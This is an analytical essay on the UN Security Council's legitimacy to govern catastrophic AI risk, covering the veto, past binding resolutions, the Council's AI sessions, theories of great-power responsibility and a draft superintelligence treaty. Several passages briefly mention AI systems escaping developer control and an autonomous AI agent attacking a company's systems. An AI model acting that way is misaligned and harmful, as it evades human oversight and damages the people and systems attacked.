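# Can the UN Security Council legitimately govern catastrophic AI risk? The veto, the membership and the proposals for reform

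## How the Security Council decides and what it has done about AI

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body that deals with war and threats to peace. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5). The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions, authorise force and make rules that every UN member is legally required to follow. Any permanent member can block any of these decisions by voting no.

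Since July 2023 the Council has met several times to discuss artificial intelligence, and scientists and company heads have warned it of catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a vast scale, for example through engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. A terrorist cell without a trained biologist might use an AI model to work out how to make and spread a pathogen. Governments were already speaking of catastrophe in 2023, when the declaration of that year's AI Safety Summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by Natorski, 2025, in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, briefed the Council in September 2026, he raised the misuse of AI for biological weapons and the danger that developers lose control of advanced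 models (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

An epidemic of that sort would cross borders, which is a reason to want rules that apply to every state. The Council is the only standing body that can make such rules on security. But two of its five veto-holders, the United States and China, also lead the world in AI, so the governments with the most to lose from strict rules could block them.

Whether such a body could govern AI legitimately depends partly on what "legitimately" means, and people confuse two meanings. Normative legitimacy is an institution's moral right to make rules. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, raised this issue when she told the Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards that they had little part in shaping (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*,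 2026). Sociological legitimacy is the belief of states or people that an institution has that right. At the same session the American delegate said that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme of control over AI. His statement is evidence of what one powerful government believes, so it counts against the sociological legitimacy of any global regulator, whether or not that belief is justified. A body may have one kind of legitimacy without the other, because governments may accept unfair rules or reject a fair institution.

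### Nine votes and no veto

The voting rule is in Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Each member has one vote. On procedural matters, such as what to put on the agenda and whom to invite to speak, any nine votes out of fifteen are enough. On everything else a resolution needs nine votes and must also escape a negative vote from a permanent member. (The Charter's wording is "the concurring votes of the permanent members", but in long-settled practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it through without endorsing it.)

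A resolution can pass with nine votes in favour and six abstentions, but it fails even with fourteen in favour if the one vote against comes from a permanent member such as Russia or the United States. The elected members can also block a resolution, but only if at least seven of them withhold their votes, which leaves at most eight in favour, one short of the nine required. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in certain votes, but not in votes on enforcement measures. Each permanent member can also block a Charter amendment that would remove the veto.

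Under two further articles, the result binds even states that had no say in it. In Article 24, the members of the UN give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. A state therefore consents once, in advance, when it joins, whereas an ordinary treaty does not bind a government that has not ratified it. At any time, 178 of the 193 members have no seat on the Council, and nine governments, under 5 per cent of the membership, can legally bind all of them if none of the five permanent members objects. Only some parts of a resolution are binding, and lawyers identify them by the verb. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but when it "calls upon" or "encourages" them to do something, it is usually only recommending it.

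The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If those measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, it can use air, sea or land forces under Article 42. An embargo on selling advanced computer chips to a particular country would clearly fall under Article 41.

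The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014 it determined that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, although the outbreak did not involve an attack. That precedent matters for AI because an AI system's escape from its developers' control would not be an act of aggression by any state either.

### Making rules for every state

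For most of its history the Council used these powers against a named country or armed group. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, all fifteen members voted for resolution 1373, which instead required every state to make it a crime to collect or provide funds for terrorist acts, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny them safe haven. The resolution has no target country and no end date. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet come into force, so the resolution imposed many of the treaty's duties on governments that had never ratified it. The Council also set up a committee of all its members and required every state to report to the committee within ninety days.

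The committee is still active. Its expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, made assessment visits in 2025 to Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia, according to the directorate's head, Natalia Gherman. Her account appears in the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026), a summary of a Council meeting that February. Both rich and poor states admit the inspectors. Speakers at the same meeting listed advanced AI among the tools that Islamic State and its affiliates now use, so the Council's oldest piece of general legislation already has some bearing on AI.

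Resolution 1540, also adopted unanimously, on 28 April 2004, is the closer model. It addresses the danger that "non-State actors" (people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority) get hold of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council decided that every state must not help them, must pass and enforce laws against their making, acquiring or using such weapons, and must control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls. Another committee of the whole Council receives national reports. In the open debate before the vote, India objected to the Council taking on a legislative role. This was a complaint about normative legitimacy from a state that the resolution would bind but that had no vote on it.

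Resolution 1540 already covers part of catastrophic AI risk. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with an AI model's help commits an act that the resolution requires every state to outlaw. But it doesn't require states to make the companies that train models test whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon, or protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals them can copy and run. A government could perhaps add such weights to its national list of controlled technology, which would bring them under the resolution's export provisions, but nothing obliges it to.

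A comparable resolution on AI would start with a finding under Article 39, say that the use of advanced AI by non-state actors to cause mass casualties is a threat to international peace and security. It could then require each state to do roughly the following:

- make it a crime to use AI to develop biological weapons or to attack hospitals, power grids and similar systems;
- oblige developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to secure the weights;
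- control the export of the chips that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems;
- report serious incidents, and the state of its own laws, to a committee of the Council.

Each item has a counterpart in resolution 1373, resolution 1540 or what Amodei asked for in September 2026. A cap on how large a company's models may be or how fast it may train them would go well beyond both resolutions, though the Charter does not appear to forbid one.

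The obstacle is political. Resolution 1540 required little of the permanent members, because it dealt with non-state actors and left those members' arsenals and treaty rights unchanged. An AI resolution with real duties for developers would first affect companies in the United States and China, and either government could veto it.

### From London's first meeting to the company heads

The British government called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, while it held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* lists the topic under the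 agenda item "maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough to cover almost any subject. The United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the verbatim record of the next meeting, has the same heading.

The United States initiated that next meeting, on 19 December 2024. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired it, according to Arab News. Some members also hosted "Arria-formula" meetings, which are informal and fall outside the Council's official business. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, lists one hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, and one hosted by Greece, France and South Korea in April 2025 on trustworthy AI.

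On 24 September 2025, South Korea convened the Council's third formal meeting on AI, by Security Council Report's (2025) count, with President Lee Jae Myung in the chair. Speakers gave graver warnings than before, calling AI a "double-edged sword" and an existential threat to humanity if states or others misuse or weaponise it (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that researchers still do not know how to guarantee that AI systems will act safely.

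The positions governments took that day have changed little since. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, Panama wanted a global framework for transparency and accountability, China wanted a global consensus on governance, and the United States opposed centralised control, arguing that overregulation could stifle innovation and further concentrate power. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points to "a certain irony" in the debate, since the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

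### The session of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency in September 2026 and invited the heads of AI companies to address the Council, some by video link, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, presided. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), four people briefed the members: Bengio, now co-chair of a scientific panel that the General Assembly had created; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models.

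Earlier that year an autonomous AI agent had attacked the systems of Delangue's company, Hugging Face, and he told the Council that the company had also used AI to defend itself. He argued from this for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he did not want fear to drive policy. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he saw the "biggest risk" as asymmetry, meaning that attackers may have stronger AI than defenders, and that a handful of firms and states may have stronger AI than all the others. Altman said the most important choices should not fall to "labs in San Francisco alone".

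Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for narrow agreements that every member state could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could contain measures like these, although the accounts of his speech do not mention him asking for one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he called the dangers serious enough for the Council and not only for ministries of economy or technology.

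Then the members spoke. The four permanent members whose requests the press reported wanted different things.

The United States did not want a global regulator. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, as saying that a fast-moving frontier was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", and that dialogue in the Council must not "drift towards global governance". He asked other governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. His reasoning was partly about democratic accountability. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports him saying that the American people's representatives will regulate on their behalf, and that other countries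 should do the same for their own people. This is a respectable position on who has the right to make rules, but by itself it leaves open what a country should do about a pathogen or a cyberattack that starts under another country's laws.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The fuller Chinese account, Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), adds a crackdown on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, restraint in military uses, and a guarantee that humans keep the final decision. Much of his speech implicitly criticized the United States. He objected to exclusive technology blocs and to pressure on other states to choose a side, and he defended each country's right to pick its own suppliers. China's requests therefore combine safety measures with a demand for open markets and open-source models, and a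 government could support either without the other.

France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when the world also had to regulate a new technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies. Although Britain is a permanent member of the Council, the concrete step he offered was to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of a different forum, the G20 group of large economies.

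In these reports, none of the four asked the Council to use Chapter VII. According to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, the session produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The session also supports a point in Natorski's study of AI diplomacy, that many companies and experts may take part but states still make the decisions. Altman and Amodei could brief the Council, but they could not propose a text or vote on it.

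### November 2026

Latvia, an elected member, took the presidency in November and held an open debate on the 24th. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) gives the theme as "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". This was wider than AI, covering drones and other uncrewed systems, and further from catastrophic risk than the September session. Representatives of 85 member states took part, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). States outside the fifteen-member Council may speak in such debates but cannot vote.

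UN secretary-general António Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) reports that he added that the countries with the most AI capability bear the most responsibility, and that the concentration of power in a few states and companies should worry everyone.

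Fu Cong called for support for the UN as the "main channel" of global technology governance and warned against overstretching the idea of national security, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported. Support for the UN as a whole does not imply support for legislation by the Security Council. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, saw no need for new foundations, holding that the Charter, international law and the responsibility of states remain as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. India came closest to the subject of resolution 1540 when its ambassador called the misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors a matter of "grave concern", as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported.

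### Talk, statements and law

The Council has done much less towards regulating AI than this calendar might suggest, and the voting rule helps to explain why. Putting a topic on the agenda is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto a debate on AI, but any of them can veto a substantive resolution.

| Form | Who has to agree | Does it bind states? | Nearest example on AI or technology |
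| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal meeting or open debate | Nine members at most, to adopt the agenda | No | 23 September 2026 |
| Informal meeting | The members that host it | No | Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 |
| Joint statement by some members | Those who sign | No | 31 December 2025 |
| Statement by the Council's president | All fifteen, by consensus | Not normally | 2021, on technology in peacekeeping |
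| Resolution | Nine members, with no veto | Yes, where the Council "decides" | None devoted to AI |

The joint statement of 31 December 2025 shows how modest the measures in the middle rows are. Slovenia drafted it as its two-year term ended, and France, Denmark and Greece joined, so four of the Council's fifteen members backed it, including one of the five permanent members. The four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace, promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for that mandate, and insisted that uses of AI must comply with international law. They took no position on how anyone should govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the vagueness was deliberate and useful, because it let interested members keep raising the subject while states remain divided over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. That reading seems fair, but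 the statement is also the most formal text on AI to come from the Council's membership, and it avoids the question of authority.

As for the last row, the Council appears to have adopted no AI-specific resolution, binding or otherwise. No account of its meetings up to 24 November 2026 mentions one. New York University's Center on International Cooperation reviewed the Council's record that autumn and found debates, statements and expert warnings, but mentioned no resolution.

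### "Aware but Unwired"

That review, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, argues that the Council knows about AI but has not effectively connected that knowledge to its own procedures. The review identifies five gaps.

The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries and conflicts. With its existing mechanisms, it struggles to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI, because private companies, opaque algorithms and shared digital infrastructure make the harm hard to trace to a state. It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39. It has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

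The Center is mostly concerned with AI in armed conflict, so not all of this applies to catastrophic risk. Better AI tools for peacekeepers, for example, would not help against an engineered pathogen. The lack of expertise does apply, and members have begun to address it. Global Issues reported that a new informal group of Council experts on technology held its first meeting on 18 November 2026. The difficulty of assigning responsibility applies too. If an AI agent attacks a hospital network and its developer, its user and the government that licensed it each blame someone else, it is not obvious whom the Council should sanction.

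The gap over Article 39 affects the Council's power to govern most directly, because the Council cannot take Chapter VII measures without first finding a threat. The Ebola resolution suggests that the law leaves room for such a finding on AI, and the Center recommends that the Council clarify the matter. The Center does not expect members to create a dedicated AI body or a new agenda item, since either would need consensus among the permanent members that "does not currently exist". It judges that the Council mostly has the procedures and bodies it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them, and that the permanent members developing military AI will resist any attempt to regulate it.

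## The case for great-power control of AI risk

Defenders of the veto usually start with the practical argument that a state strong enough to wreck a security rule will keep only to rules it has agreed to, so an organisation that wants to restrain such states must let them reject its rules. On AI, they argue that no limit on the most dangerous systems can work without the United States and China, and that neither will let other governments set one over its objection.

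That is a claim about what works, and a defender needs a further argument to show that great-power control is legitimate. One possible argument is that everyone, including weak states, does better under a rule that the strong will keep than under a fairer rule that they would ignore. Another is that the strong earn their privileges by taking on duties that nobody else can perform. The founders of the United Nations relied mostly on the first, and the scholar Hedley Bull gave the best-known version of the second.

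### The bargain of 1945

The people who wrote the UN Charter had watched the League of Nations fail without several of the great powers. The United States never joined the League, founded in 1920, because the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty that created it. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. The Soviet Union joined only in 1934, and the League expelled it five years later for attacking Finland. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because American companies could have gone on selling it. An embargo on AI chips would have the same weakness if the United States did not join, because American companies could go on selling them.

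Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the outline of the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Stalin later wanted the veto to cover even what the Council could discuss, and he gave way only in June, after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow. Without that concession, a permanent member could have vetoed the Council's debates on AI. At the founding conference in San Francisco, smaller states led by Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, tried to limit the veto further. Australia proposed to keep it for sanctions and force but remove it from the Council's efforts to settle disputes peacefully. The amendment lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions.

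The sponsoring governments defended the veto in a joint statement on 7 June, arguing that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He ripped up a copy in front of them. The US Senate approved the Charter that July by 89 votes to 2.

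The League of Nations' Council needed unanimity for most decisions, so any member could block them. The UN Charter restricted this veto to the Security Council's five permanent members. Small states gave up their protection against being outvoted, and in return they got an organisation that the great powers would join.

The Senate had kept the United States out of the League, which made the American threat to walk away credible. A year later, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to suspend the veto for violations of atomic controls, and the Soviet Union refused. But the threat was also a negotiating position. Evatt's amendment would have kept the veto on force and sanctions, and nobody found out whether the great powers would have walked away over losing the rest. The history therefore supports giving the great powers some veto more strongly than it supports giving them one as broad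 as they got.

### Rights in exchange for duties

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, tried to explain how states keep a degree of order among themselves with no government above them. He counted the great powers among the institutions that maintain this order, alongside the balance of power, international law, diplomacy and war.

According to Bull, a great power must have a first-rank army and be recognised by other states, and by its own leaders and people, as having special rights and duties. It has a right to a say in any question that affects the peace of the whole system, and a duty to adjust its own policies in light of its responsibility for that peace. By this test, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany did not properly count as great powers, despite their strength.

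In their relations with one another, the great powers have a duty to preserve the general balance of power, avoid or control crises, and limit any wars between them. Bull thought they also contribute to order by using their dominance over other states. They can act alone in their own regions, respect one another's spheres of influence, or act jointly. Bull recognized that this use of dominance is harder to see as a public service, and he held that great powers could manage the system only while enough other states accepted them as its managers. To keep that acceptance, they should avoid spelling out their privileges too formally, refrain from conspicuous disorder, meet some of the world's demands for just change, and bring in rising regional powers as partners.

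On this account, a great power would have specific duties to other states on AI. For example, it would warn its rivals when a model built on its territory escaped control, and it would accept limits on its own AI companies for the sake of countries that have none. A state with no veto could reasonably accept such an arrangement.

But the Charter fits the theory only loosely. It writes the privilege into law and names the five holders, the kind of formality Bull advised against. A permanent member also keeps its seat however badly it performs. The UN can expel a state that persistently violates the Charter, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, and a permanent member could veto its own expulsion.

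### Why outvoted states defect

The other argument, that a rule powerful states will keep is better than a fairer one they would ignore, has a mathematical version. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003, a working paper later published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) examines why so many international bodies, including NATO, require unanimity. Standard theories of voting mostly favour majority rule, but they assume that someone can make the losers comply, which is usually not the case between sovereign states.

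In their model, a group of states faces a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each joint action works only if every member takes part, and then each gains the same benefit, B. A member favours the action if taking part would cost it less than B and opposes it if the cost would be more. Only the member knows its own cost, and nobody knows in advance which side any member will be on in later votes.

Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose there are fifteen members, the benefit is 10, and the cost is either 5 or 17. A supporter then gains 5 from joint action and an opponent loses 7. With nine supporters the group gains 45 and loses 42, so acting is worthwhile overall. With eight it gains 40 and loses 49. Before they know which side they will be on, all fifteen should therefore want a rule of nine votes. In general, the best quota is the smallest whole number that is at least

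N × (high cost − B) / (high cost − low cost),

where N is the number of members.

If a court or a police force could enforce the vote, that would be the end of the matter. Without one, each of the six outvoted members can refuse to take part and save itself 7, and its refusal also ruins the action for everyone else. The only thing holding it back is the future. In the model, any refusal ends cooperation for good, so a state that defects gives up everything it would have gained from later decisions. An outvoted member complies only if

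high cost − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U.

Here U is the average gain per member from each decision under the voting rule. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values a gain at the next decision compared with the same gain now. δ is higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often.

Suppose that each of the fifteen members independently favours nine measures in ten. U is then about 3.8 under the nine-vote rule, and outvoted members comply only if δ is at least about 0.65. If governments care less about the future than that, the rule collapses. Raising the quota to eleven or thirteen would not save it, because any outvoted member can still save 7 by refusing. Only unanimity removes the temptation, because nobody is outvoted. All fifteen agree on only about one measure in five, and U falls to about 1, but this is still better than a majority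 rule that members break. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in general, the best rule states will keep is the efficient majority above some critical value of δ and unanimity below it. No quota in between is ever optimal.

They also show that over a middle range of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for minor ones. This somewhat resembles the Charter, which allows a veto on substantive matters but requires only nine votes on procedural ones. Majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences or can compensate the losers, though compensation fails if governments care too little about the future.

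Parts of this argument fit AI well. A halt to dangerous training works only if every state capable of such training takes part. A government that expects to win a decisive lead soon also has little reason to value future votes in an international body, so its δ is low. Both points favour requiring unanimity among the states that could build the most dangerous systems.

But the Security Council's veto differs from the unanimity rule in Maggi and Morelli's model, where members are equals when they choose the rule and either all of them have a veto or none do. Only five of the UN's 193 members have a veto, so when the Council binds a state like Brazil or India against its will, that state has the same reason to defect as any outvoted member in the model. Under the paper's assumptions, unequal rules are harder to sustain than the best equal rule, because members who get less out of the organisation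 have less to lose by defecting.

The paper's support for a veto held only by the powerful comes in its conclusion. Countries that would lose less if the organisation broke up cannot be punished as severely, so for middling values of δ the best rule would give the veto to them alone. Maggi and Morelli call this their "initial intuition" and leave the analysis to others. The conjecture is plausible, but for AI it would give the veto to whichever states could best manage without cooperation, and those need not be the five named in the Charter.

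The model also assumes that a failed vote today doesn't affect the choices available tomorrow. If dangerous technology spreads while governments disagree, delay does more harm than the model accounts for, and requiring unanimity looks worse.

### An executive council of two

The fullest application of great-power reasoning to AI would bypass the Security Council. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until the dangers are under control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks such a system would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the number used to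 train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

An Executive Council governs the arrangement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts and funds the budget, approves inspections of suspected violations, and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. Both governments must agree to any new decision, and either can veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council may invite other parties to the treaty to join its discussions.

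American and Chinese inspectors must also give written, on-site approval for every run between the two thresholds, anywhere in the world. A laboratory in Brazil or France would need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

Scher and colleagues give mostly practical reasons. The United States and China are home to most frontier AI development. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Since neither trusts the other, each must be able to check compliance for itself. A small council can also amend the rules quickly as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues expect that once the two countries agree, their influence, members' continued access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions will bring in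 nearly every other state. They concede that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

The draft's two vetoes make deadlock favour caution, whereas deadlock in the Security Council favours developers. If the Security Council fails to agree, there is no new rule and companies carry on as before. Under the draft, the ban stays in force if the Executive Council fails to agree, and a single inspector's refusal stops a training run. This works only if both governments have already accepted the ban, and getting them to do so is the hard part.

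The paper also offers little support for the present list of permanent members. It leaves open who would join the Executive Council later, and says only that the permanent members, like other states with large economic or military resources, will sign if it suits their interests. The treaty would deal harshly with states that stay outside it, through export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues argue that this is justified because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and a government that doubts the danger would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

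### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two sides announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

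The two governments gave different accounts even of the terminology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The subjects proposed for US-China talks are close to the centre of catastrophic AI risk. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for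 testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel was still mostly an intention when the leaders announced it. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country.

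Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Global Times, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel.

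There is some evidence that the two leading powers will discuss shared dangers, but very little that they will limit their own developers. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The dialogue also bypasses the Security Council. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance but still wanted the UN to have the central role.

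### Would the great powers do the job?

Bull himself later argued, in the 1980 essay *The Great Irresponsibles?*, that the United States and the Soviet Union were failing to live up to their role as great powers. A critic could make the same charge over AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI called for care, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A government could refuse a global regulator and still do its duty by regulating strictly at home. But in Bull's account, great powers owe their duties to other states as well, and those states would need some way to tell whether Washington was performing them.

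The usual reply to the charge of neglect is that shutting the great powers out would not make them any more responsible. This is true, but it only shows that they should be in the room. American and Chinese consent may well be necessary for a limit on American and Chinese companies. It does not follow that either government must be able to block a rule requiring every state to outlaw AI-designed pathogens, or that Britain, France and Russia need the same power. And if the privilege rests on duties, a state that declines the duties has a weaker claim to stop others from acting. (The further complaint, that each veto-holder would be judging rules for its own companies, is a large part of the case against the veto.)

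Great powers might also cooperate in ways that disadvantage other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between them, and it lets only the five states with a veto keep nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. An AI equivalent would keep advanced chips and models away from other countries in the name of safety while the two leading AI powers went on building. Defenders can point out that the nuclear treaty has 191 parties, so many governments have preferred an unequal rule to none. That is decent evidence of sociological legitimacy, although some of those governments had little choice.

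The draft treaty addresses this worry better, because its ban applies to the two states that run it, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. The Security Council has a different check, which an executive council of two would lack, because its five permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to pass anything.

The objection with the most recent evidence is that the two powers are too busy racing each other to manage AI risk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China protested, Global Times reported. The dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved after the leaders met, according to The Straits Times. McGuire explained that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.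 Governments in either position have a reason to delay any agreement that would fix their current ranking.

The great powers managed some of the dangers of the Cold War despite their rivalry. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms in 1972, while competing almost everywhere else. This is good evidence that rivals could cooperate on AI incidents. If an agent built in one country accidentally shuts down a hospital in the other, both governments want to prevent the victim from mistaking the accident for an attack. The evidence is weaker for limits on development, where each side could gain by cheating while the other complied. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count missile silos, but satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. The proposal by Scher and colleagues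 therefore relies on inspecting the chips themselves, which requires far more trust and access than a hotline does.

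## The case against rule by five veto-holders

Critics of the Security Council can accept that no limit on American and Chinese AI companies will work without American and Chinese consent, and still deny that five governments have the right to decide for everyone else. They usually complain that votes on the Council are unequal, that whole regions have no permanent seat, and that the veto-holders would be ruling on their own companies. Each complaint rests on a different principle, and a reform that answers one can make another worse. Giving two African states permanent seats with vetoes, for example, would partly answer the complaint about regions, but seven governments would then have a privilege that the other 186 lack.

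### Unequal votes

The first complaint is based on the premise that everyone bound by a rule should have an equal say in making it. If so, the Council has no right to pass a binding resolution on AI, because most of the states it would bind have no vote and only five have a veto.

The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's population, and most of those people live in China. The other four together have under 8 per cent. India, the most populous country, has no permanent seat.

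The best reply is that equal votes for states would not give people an equal say either. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous members make up a majority of the Assembly but have under 5 per cent of the world's people. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose own theory of legitimacy is democratic, objects to one state, one vote partly for this reason in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015). He also fears that a majority of foreign governments would impose laws that a country's own legal and political system could not absorb.

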